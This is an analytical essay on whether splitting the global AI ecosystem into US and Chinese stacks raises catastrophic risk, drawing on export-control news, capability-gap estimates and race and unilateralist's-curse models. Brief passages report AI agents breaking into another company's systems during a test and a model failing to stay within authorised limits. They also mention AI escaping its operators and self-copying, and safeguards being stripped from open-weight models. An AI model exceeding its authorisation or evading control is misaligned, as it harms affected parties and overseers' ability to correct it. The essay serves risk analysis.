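# Does Fragmentation of the Global AI Ecosystem Raise or Lower Catastrophic Risk?

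## What a fragmented AI ecosystem is and how far it has gone

An AI stack is the set of layers that an artificial intelligence service depends on: specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the models that run there, the data behind the models, the applications people use, and the rules and public institutions around all of these. Fragmentation is the splitting of these layers into separate national or bloc systems with restricted exchange between them. A bloc is a state or group of states that shares a stack and restricts rivals' access to it. Fragmentation is a matter of degree and can go far in one layer while hardly affecting another.

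The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and China has since used funding and regulation to support its own suppliers. Lang, Duranton and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group describe two increasingly incompatible AI stacks in *The Great Divide* (2026). They had reported in 2024 that companies and countries could still combine parts of both. People who fear this split expect rival developers to rush, know less about each other's models and keep quiet about accidents. Others think the split offers some protection, because separate systems may not all fail at once and no single government or company would control them all.

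They disagree about catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale: mass deaths, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or a permanent loss of human control or political freedom. AI could cause such harm in four ways. Someone may deliberately misuse a system, for example to make a biological weapon. A system may cause an unintended disaster, through an accident or because its operators lose control of it. States may go to war over AI or with its help. A small group in a government or company may use AI to seize power and keep it. Fragmentation could make some of these more likely and others less likely. For example, cutting a rival off from chips could slow its weapons programmes but also give it a new reason to fight over the places where chips are made.

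### Chips

American controls began with hardware, and by late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were both restricting the trade. In 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers, but US controls still cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed in November 2026 that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

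Chinese policy now limits H200 sales to China more than US export controls do. Beijing wants Chinese companies to rely on domestic processors, and it requires state-funded data centres to use only these. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November while Chinese officials withheld approval for bulk imports, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That is about five months of Nvidia's sales of AI accelerators (chips for training and running models) in China at the pace of early 2026.

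TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives sales figures from the research firm IDC. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and three smaller Chinese firms together held another 19% of the market.

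Counting chips makes the Chinese chip industry look stronger than it is, because Chinese chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI computing power at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have more than half of their home market, but Nvidia still leads in chips for training the most advanced models.

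A good deal of AI hardware still reaches China. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s within a few months, CNA's sources said, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules allow. Smugglers also bring in some chips. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia, though this evidence is suggestive and not a direct count. Switching to Huawei's chips is harder than the sales figures imply, because most production code for Nvidia's CUDA platform needs rewriting before it will run on them. Within the Western bloc, there is hardly any separation further up the supply chain. A single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

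### Data centres and the rule of November 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025. Foreign companies have a negligible share of the cloud market in both China and the United States.

The chip controls covered shipments to China and to Chinese companies, but until recently a Chinese company could still legally rent time on the same chips in a Southeast Asian data centre, as the law firm A&O Shearman's note *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a rule against this. BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

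Under the rule, in force since 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", its measure of theoretical chip speed. That is about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which credits the figure to TechCrunch. Single Chinese companies have been buying far more, at 10,000 H200s each. Operators cannot get under the limit by spreading customers over several sites if those sites pool their computing. The rule also covers chips already in a foreign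 data centre if the operator later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Operators that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, though buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

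It is unclear how much the rule will separate the two stacks. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the rule exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, the software behind shopping and video suggestions. The rule also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced, along with its export control on the weights (the trained parameters) of certain advanced models. On 17 November, Beijing threatened countermeasures.

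Lang and colleagues found that companies outside the two superpowers can still mix American and Chinese layers, because they face fewer legal hurdles and the engineering costs remain manageable. Licensing of this kind leaves companies in the five newly listed countries less room to do so, even though those countries have not chosen a side.

### Models

Models cross borders more easily than chips do, though unevenly. Chinese developers release most of their leading models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Lang and colleagues report that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late 2025. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro by running it on Nvidia chips in the cloud, without needing anyone in China to provide access.

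Leading American developers mostly sell access to their models and keep the weights private. Their best systems are largely unavailable to customers in China, which is why Apple works with Alibaba there and with OpenAI elsewhere. Governments have begun to restrict access to models as well. The US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend foreign access to its newest model, and China has drafted controls on exporting models.

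A model can belong to both stacks at once. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips but did at least part of the training on Nvidia hardware. Lang and colleagues expect each side to tune its models increasingly closely to its own chips, which would make switching to the other side's chips harder even where no law forbids it.

### Data, standards and safety institutions

Data rules and privacy law limit what companies may move across borders, especially personal, commercial and government records. Both sides still largely share the public web, which supplies much of the general training text. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a rival's model, a practice called distillation, without any exchange of files.

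*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) distinguishes technical interoperability, meaning that systems can connect and work together, from regulatory interoperability, meaning that the rules of different countries overlap and agree. The American and Chinese stacks are losing technical interoperability at the chip layer. Regulatory interoperability is weak even among allies. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk and imposes documentation and monitoring requirements on the high-risk ones. The United States, as of October 2025, when research for the paper ended, had no federal law on systems such as chatbots and a growing number of state laws. The paper cites datasets of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 international standards that bear on AI, so a company can face a complicated set of rules even without dealing with a hostile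 state.

Safety institutions are national too. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test advanced models for their own governments. CAISI could examine DeepSeek V4 because its weights were public, but a foreign institute needs the developer's consent to test a closed model. The US and Chinese governments have agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but what it would cover and how it would work remain unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

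### How far apart the models are

Published estimates put Chinese models about two to eight months behind American ones, and most of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates measure. The size of the gap matters because a separate Chinese stack would add little to the dangers from the most capable systems if Chinese models were years behind.

CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months. The agency used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI estimated these values from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks in five equally weighted fields (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences,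 abstract reasoning and mathematics). It then put the models on a scale where a 200-point increase triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than twelve times the odds. The gap is put at eight months because DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. A gap in months therefore measures how long ago the leader was at the same level. When the leader is improving quickly, a gap of a few months can mean a large difference in what the two models can do today.

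DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of two months, since they put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The disagreement with CAISI is mostly about which tests to count. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96% and V4 scored 90%. On PortBench, a private software test built by CAISI, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, and test questions can leak into training data, so private tests are probably the better guide to general ability. CAISI also chose its suite in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its own set-up for errors. But CAISI is an agency of the US, one of the two rivals, and outsiders cannot check its private tests.

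Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models from any country typically trail the best models of any kind by about four months. It measures this lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. The CAISI evaluation used a different mix of tests and covers one Chinese model at one date. Epoch's estimate is a measure of how soon a capability becomes available in a model anyone can download. CAISI's figure is a closer measure of the gap between the two countries' best models, although it dates from the spring of 2026 and both sides have released stronger models since.

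The gap looks even smaller when measured by user preference. On the Arena leaderboard, where people vote between two anonymous answers, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points in March 2026, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). On a standard Elo scale, that lead means voters would pick the American model about 56 times in 100. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models, so these votes are weak evidence of how the models compare on the hard tasks that matter for catastrophic risk.

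China is much further behind in chips than in models. Bessent called it "probably many years behind" in chips. He has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI's production estimate also suggests a wide gap. Rented computing, imported and smuggled Nvidia chips, and open publication have probably all helped Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier. If so, separating the hardware completely could widen the gap in models after some delay.

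### Fragmentation, hostility and the number of developers

Arguments about fragmentation are often really about hostility between states or the number of developers. Any of these three can change without the others changing.

Fragmentation and hostility between states can occur separately. Two hostile states can share a chip supply, and Nvidia was still the largest single seller of AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, after nearly four years of American controls. Separation can also grow while relations improve. The November rule took effect on the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen amid talk of a "very special relationship". The European Union and the United States have let their AI rules diverge without becoming enemies.

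Fragmentation is also distinct from the number of developers. China alone has DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and Xiaomi, all building models within one bloc and often on top of each other's open weights. If the Chinese government merged them into a single national project, the world would have fewer developers but the same degree of fragmentation. If the United States dropped all its chip controls, fragmentation would decrease, but the number of developers would not immediately change.

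These differences affect what a remedy can do. A company that rushes out a model because it fears a competitor in the same city would do so even if there were no border, so integrating the stacks would not slow it down. Fear of a war over Taiwan comes in good part from hostility, but also from the world's shared dependence on a chip foundry there, which is a product of integration.

### Compared with what

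Whether fragmentation raises or lowers risk also depends on what it is compared with. The most practical baseline is the partial separation of late 2026, in which Chinese companies still buy some American chips and Americans still download Chinese models. The question is then how a further step, such as strict enforcement of the data-centre rule or an end to open-weight releases from China, would change the risk.

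Fragmentation can also be compared with a single integrated market, where developers everywhere could buy the same chips and face broadly similar rules. This might make testing and warnings easier to share. Competition could still be fierce, and if most users settled on a few similar models, a fault in those models could affect users everywhere at once.

Some writers have a third scenario in mind, in which one company, government or coalition runs a single dominant project and everyone else depends on it. This would remove most of the pressure to race, but it would also put a great deal of power in a few hands and leave no comparable system to catch the project's mistakes. Separate stacks therefore look far better compared with this scenario than with an integrated market.

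Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people answering different versions of the question. For example, someone can believe both that two rival stacks are safer than one all-powerful project and that the November rule made the world a little more dangerous.

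## How competition between blocs affects the care developers take

The most common argument that fragmentation raises catastrophic risk is that competition makes developers rush. Testing a model, fixing its faults and protecting it from theft all take time, and a developer that expects a rival to finish first has a reason to skimp on them. Governments could reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

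Separate AI stacks could make rivals more hostile, leave them knowing less about each other, or widen the gap in their capabilities. Researchers have modelled all three effects, and some of their results count against the argument that competition between blocs makes developers rush.

### A simple race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner switches on its AI, so the losers' precautions don't affect whether it works safely.

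A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster. The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

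The teams' choices settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. For example, with e = 1 and µ = 2, team A might draw a capability of 1.5 and team B a capability of 1.2. How much care each team takes depends on what it knows.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capability, even its own, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or half a percentage point. Winning is worth s more than losing, so the expected gain is 0.005 × s. But the cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. Since s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

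If each team knows only its own capability, c, then in equilibrium it chooses a safety level of s = c/2. Team A, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, and team B, with a capability of 1.2, chooses 0.6. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so A wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% chance of disaster.

If both teams know both capabilities, B has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which would give it a score of 1.2. A can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than the gap between their capabilities, 0.3. A still wins, but now with a 70% chance of disaster. If B had drawn a capability of 0.4, the gap would have been more than 1 and A could have taken every precaution.

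Averaging over all possible draws gives the figures below, which follow from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues with µ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lower enmity usually reduces the risk and never increases it. Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by skimping on safety. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

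In the model, risk is never higher when teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, than when they know more. When enmity between teams is greatest, teams that know each other's capabilities run more risk than teams that know only their own. Blocs that stopped publishing research and built on separate hardware would know less about each other, which lowers risk in the model. By the same logic, a US government test that finds a Chinese model is a few months behind could do harm by letting both sides know that the race is close.

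That would be a lot to conclude from so simple a model. Its formulas give the opposite result in some cases: with e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67% when teams know every team's capability and 78% when each knows only its own. Teams also choose their precautions only once, so none can respond to a rival slowing down by doing the same. The model covers only information about who is ahead, not accident warnings or methods for making AI safer, so its result gives no reason to keep those secret.

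### When knowing more about a rival helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)), where a higher m makes a lead in score more decisive. Suppose two states are level and one gives up 0.1 of safety to move faster, raising its score by 0.1. With m = 10, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 73%, which may justify the risk. With m = 2, it rises only to about 55%.

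When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, and those that are close cut their precautions. The second effect outweighs the first only in decisive races. In the main numerical example in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. Below that, secrecy is riskier, because a weak state that cannot see how far behind it is may gamble on catching up.

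They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built quickly in response, and by 1961, when it discovered the error, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, a public success by a rival that was only slightly ahead, also set off a race. These cases fit the model after the fact, and missile numbers are a poor measure of how carefully either side worked, so they do little to confirm the mechanism.

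The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on how decisive governments think the AI race is. An official who thinks the first country to reach some level of AI will dominate the rest has the most to gain from cutting corners when a rival is close. If being a few months late does little harm, openness helps.

Openness looks even better when developers can watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that chance is low, they race. If it is high, the only stable outcome of the kind the paper mainly studies is for both to hold back, even without an agreement. If it is intermediate, either outcome can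 sustain itself, so the firms may race only because they expect each other to.

At the safety boundary, the firms' profits grow faster if they all race than if they all pace. Pacing together is better for them only if the yearly hazard of disaster from racing is larger than the yearly profit growth it adds. If racing adds ten percentage points to profit growth, firms that care only about profit will prefer it until the hazard reaches about 10% a year. Most people would want them to stop long before that, since the firms in this model ignore the harm to everyone else.

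Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This makes it harder for firms to hold back, because each can build a larger lead before its rival notices and reacts. This reverses the 2013 result, and I think it is the better guide to blocs that will compete for years, since they will have many chances to react to each other. The paper is about firms, and Fudenberg and Koh say only that the results might carry over to the United States and China.

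### When one side is behind

Separation may also change how far one rival is ahead of the other, especially if one bloc controls the best chips. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states whose understanding of a risky technology improves over time. Each can deploy early, which improves its chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that harms both, or wait until it knows how to reduce the danger.

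When two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind waits unless it catches up. When they are highly hostile and the one behind is fairly capable, it gambles by taking less care. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, because the state can then achieve as much with more care. Cutting a rival off from technology could therefore make it give up or make it reckless, depending on how far behind it ends up. China is months behind the United States in models and, by most accounts, years behind in chips. If relations were bad enough, partial controls that kept Chinese developers slightly behind could be worse than either free trade or fully effective controls.

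*Safety Not Guaranteed* also argues that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can raise total risk if it persuades states to deploy something they would not otherwise have deployed. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who may be willing to deploy it anyway. More safety research alone therefore does not necessarily make a race less dangerous.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

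Some people accept most of this and still favour chip controls. They argue that developers can stop racing once they are far enough ahead. If China cannot obtain enough advanced chips, American developers gain a longer lead and can use part of it for testing and safety research without losing first place. The 2013 model gives this some support. When capabilities are public in that model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead means more care until precautions are complete.

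*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long a follower would take to catch up if the leader paused. The follower starts six months behind. It improves through its own research, which speeds up as its computing power grows, and by learning from the leader, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. At the start, learning from the leader accounts for 81% of its progress. During a pause, the follower would have less and less to copy, and it would take 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would take only 4.4 months.

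On those numbers, a rival's shortage of chips gives a leader that wants to stop and work on safety more than seven extra months. Restrictions on copying would add more. But Gan presents the numbers as illustrations and takes the 12-month input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The amount of extra time depends on assumptions about things nobody has measured, such as how quickly ideas spread between countries.

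Whether a lead reduces risk also depends on how the leader uses it. In Gan's model, some domestic safety rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the global risk of one. They slow the leader late in the race, when AI is most powerful, and let a less careful follower catch up.

Controls may also fail to produce a lasting lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, who argue that Chinese firms will smuggle chips, design around the limits and remove American parts from their products. It also cites an analysis from the Brookings Institution, another think tank, which suggests that controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Given the large gap in chip production, I doubt that efficiency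 can fully make up for a severe shortage. It can plausibly make up for part of one, which would leave China in the position of a capable state slightly behind.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a broader case against trying to win. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Advocates of racing believe that AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other country. They see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced than if both did.

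Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of these numbers. They cut the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, because of the added danger. Part of that danger comes from having less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or use it for safety work, before the next one arrives. Much safety testing is also useful only if someone can stop when a test goes badly.

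They then cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage may be out of reach. A small lead may not be enough to dominate rivals, who can train on the leader's outputs or steal its models and might sabotage its data centres. Racing alone now has no higher payoff than mutual restraint, so they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in the strict sense. With their revised numbers, a country that races gets 3 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. A country that holds back gets 3 if its rival also holds back and 0 if its rival races. Racing still does at least as well in both cases, and better in one. Their argument depends on the further claim that each country affects what the other does. They argue that racing convinces a rival that it must race too, while restraint, cooperation or deterrence makes the rival less likely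 to race. They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

Advocates of speed reply that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing down would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this may be right for technical work but not for laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however good the models are.

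Some of their objections do not apply to someone who wants chip controls in order to slow down safely. They define racing as both hurrying one's own developers and holding back the rival's, but a government could do only the second. That policy would still face the difficulty of keeping a lead and the danger of provoking China. The argument about lost research time would not apply, provided that the government made its own developers slow down.

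That proviso is a weak point in the case for a lead, because the lead belongs to a country but companies decide how much care to take. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may all be ahead of every Chinese developer, but none of them can slow down if it is only weeks ahead of the other two. The American companies would need some rule or understanding among themselves before they could use the national lead to spend more time on safety.

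### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in the 2013 model behaves similarly, since its care depends on the size of its lead. But Anthropic's closest competitor could as easily be another American company, such as OpenAI, as a Chinese one.

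The White House opposed slowing down, and President Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). For evidence on China, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on a 2025 review by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor known investment showed the country racing to AGI. That review is too early to show how Beijing has responded to the American position.

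Company leaders had begun to ask for a slower pace by then. Fudenberg and Koh describe how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Critics said that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. The race models describe companies that would gladly slow down if everyone else did, so these statements do not show that competition has stopped pushing companies to move fast.

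The laboratories' actions are more informative, because they also stopped work without waiting for rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

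These decisions are evidence against the view that competition leaves developers no room for care, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would accept falling behind. The training pauses lasted weeks, while estimates of the American lead over China run to months, so the pauses had little effect on the international race. They also followed serious failures that could have led to lawsuits or new regulation, which might make a company stop however close its rivals were.

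All of these companies are American, so even a clear record of haste or caution among them would mostly reflect competition within one bloc. Companies also have a motive to blame China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against rules on copyrighted training material. Chip controls, worse relations between Washington and Beijing, and far more capable models all arrived within about four years, so the events of 2026 cannot show how much of the pressure on developers comes from the separation of the stacks.

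## When one bloc's failure is enough to harm everyone

Competition may change how careful each developer is, but the number of developers also matters, because some disasters need only one failure anywhere in the world. Borders would do little to stop an AI system that had escaped its operators and could copy itself from machine to machine. The same goes for an attack tool that anyone can download, which could be used against a hospital in Brazil whether it came from Hangzhou or San Francisco.

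A bloc cannot protect itself from harms like these just by being careful, because its safety also depends on the least careful developer in the rival bloc. By contrast, separation can lower the risk of harms that happen only if every system fails.

### Counting the chances

Suppose that each of n developers has a chance p of causing such a disaster over some period, and that the failures are independent. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

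If each developer poses a 2% risk (an invented figure), the total risk is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, with two developers and 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.76%, with four. When the risk per developer is this small, doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the total risk.

Separation may also change p. If it made two developers rush and raised p from 2% to 3%, their combined risk would rise from 3.96% to 5.91%. If it made them more careful and lowered p to 1%, their combined risk would be 1.99%, about the same as for a single developer at 2%. Four developers would each need a p of about 0.5% to match that.

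Dividing the world's existing developers, at least seven of them Chinese, into two blocs does not change n. Separation raises n when governments pay for national developers that would not otherwise exist. It lowers n when a shortage of chips keeps some developers from building anything capable of causing the disaster. If chip controls stopped two of four developers from doing so, the risk would fall from 7.76% to 3.96%. But if the remaining two then took fewer precautions and p doubled from 2% to 4%, the risk would rise to 7.84%.

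Developers also differ in how careful they are. If one has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another has a 10% chance, the combined risk is 10.9%. Making the careful developer perfectly safe would only lower this to 10%, while halving the careless developer's risk would lower it to about 6%. Even a government that cared only about its own citizens could gain more from a rival's safety improvements than from further improvements at home. Separate stacks make it harder to help a rival improve its safety.

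The combined risk also depends on how independent the failures are. If ten developers all used the same methods and always failed together, their combined risk would stay at 2%, the same as for one developer. If their failures were fully independent, it would be 18.3%. Variety among systems is therefore a disadvantage when one failure is enough to harm everyone, because each different design adds another chance of failure.

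### Why the most optimistic actor decides

The formula also applies to decisions that people make deliberately and with good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take some step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want what is best for the world, but each has to estimate whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most will probably see that, but the step still goes ahead if one of them gets it wrong. For example, Thomas Austin, a grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

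In the model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If V is −1, a single agent acts wrongly only when its error is greater than 1, which happens 15.9% of the time. With more agents, the average estimate gets closer to V, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone acts, tends to move further above V.

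The table applies the model to a harmful step (V = −1) and to an equally useful one (V = +1).

| Agents who can act alone | Chance the harmful step goes ahead | Chance nobody takes the useful step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% |
| 7 | 70.2% | under 0.001% |

The last column supports having many independent actors, since they almost guarantee that someone tries a good idea. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record does not support discouraging people from acting alone, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This argument is weaker for actions that nobody can undo. If everyone wrongly refuses to publish something useful, someone can still publish it next year, but no one can take back a published weapon design.

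Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents should first share their data and reasoning. If that fails or is impractical, each should act only when its estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, so a developer that knows three others could take the same step should want much stronger evidence before taking it. Fragmentation makes sharing harder. Developers who cannot see each other's test results cannot correct each other's mistakes, and their errors are more likely to be independent. Real developers also profit from releasing AI systems, so they will probably act more readily than the unselfish agents in the model.

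### Several governments or a single authority

Giving the decision to one body removes the curse. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) illustrate this in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, with a deliberately arbitrary rule that the tallest member of the group decides. With four agents, this rule reduces the chance of a harmful step from 49.9% to 15.9%. But they point out that it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own errors or biases.

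In the model, a single authority that overrates the harmful step by one standard deviation, perhaps because it owns the company that would profit, would approve the step 50% of the time. That is as bad as having four unbiased agents who can each take the step alone.

Several governments are therefore more dangerous than a single authority when any one of them can do something irreversible that affects everyone, provided their judgment is about as good as the single authority's would be. A single authority is more dangerous when it has a strong bias that nobody can overrule, or when the same mistake under separate governments would have stayed in one country. If a world regulator approved a faulty system for running power grids, many countries might install it at once. With separate regulators, a blackout in one country could warn the others.

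The curse works in reverse when everyone has to agree. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so the one most pessimistic about it can block it. A world of several blocs may therefore take too many actions that one bloc can take alone and too few that require every bloc to agree.

### Why open-weight releases fit the curse

One developer can publish a model's weights without anyone else's consent, the release affects people everywhere, and nobody can reverse it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that users can strip out an open model's safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them. People with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

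A developer can switch off a closed model for all its users, but it cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded. In June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models. The company could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

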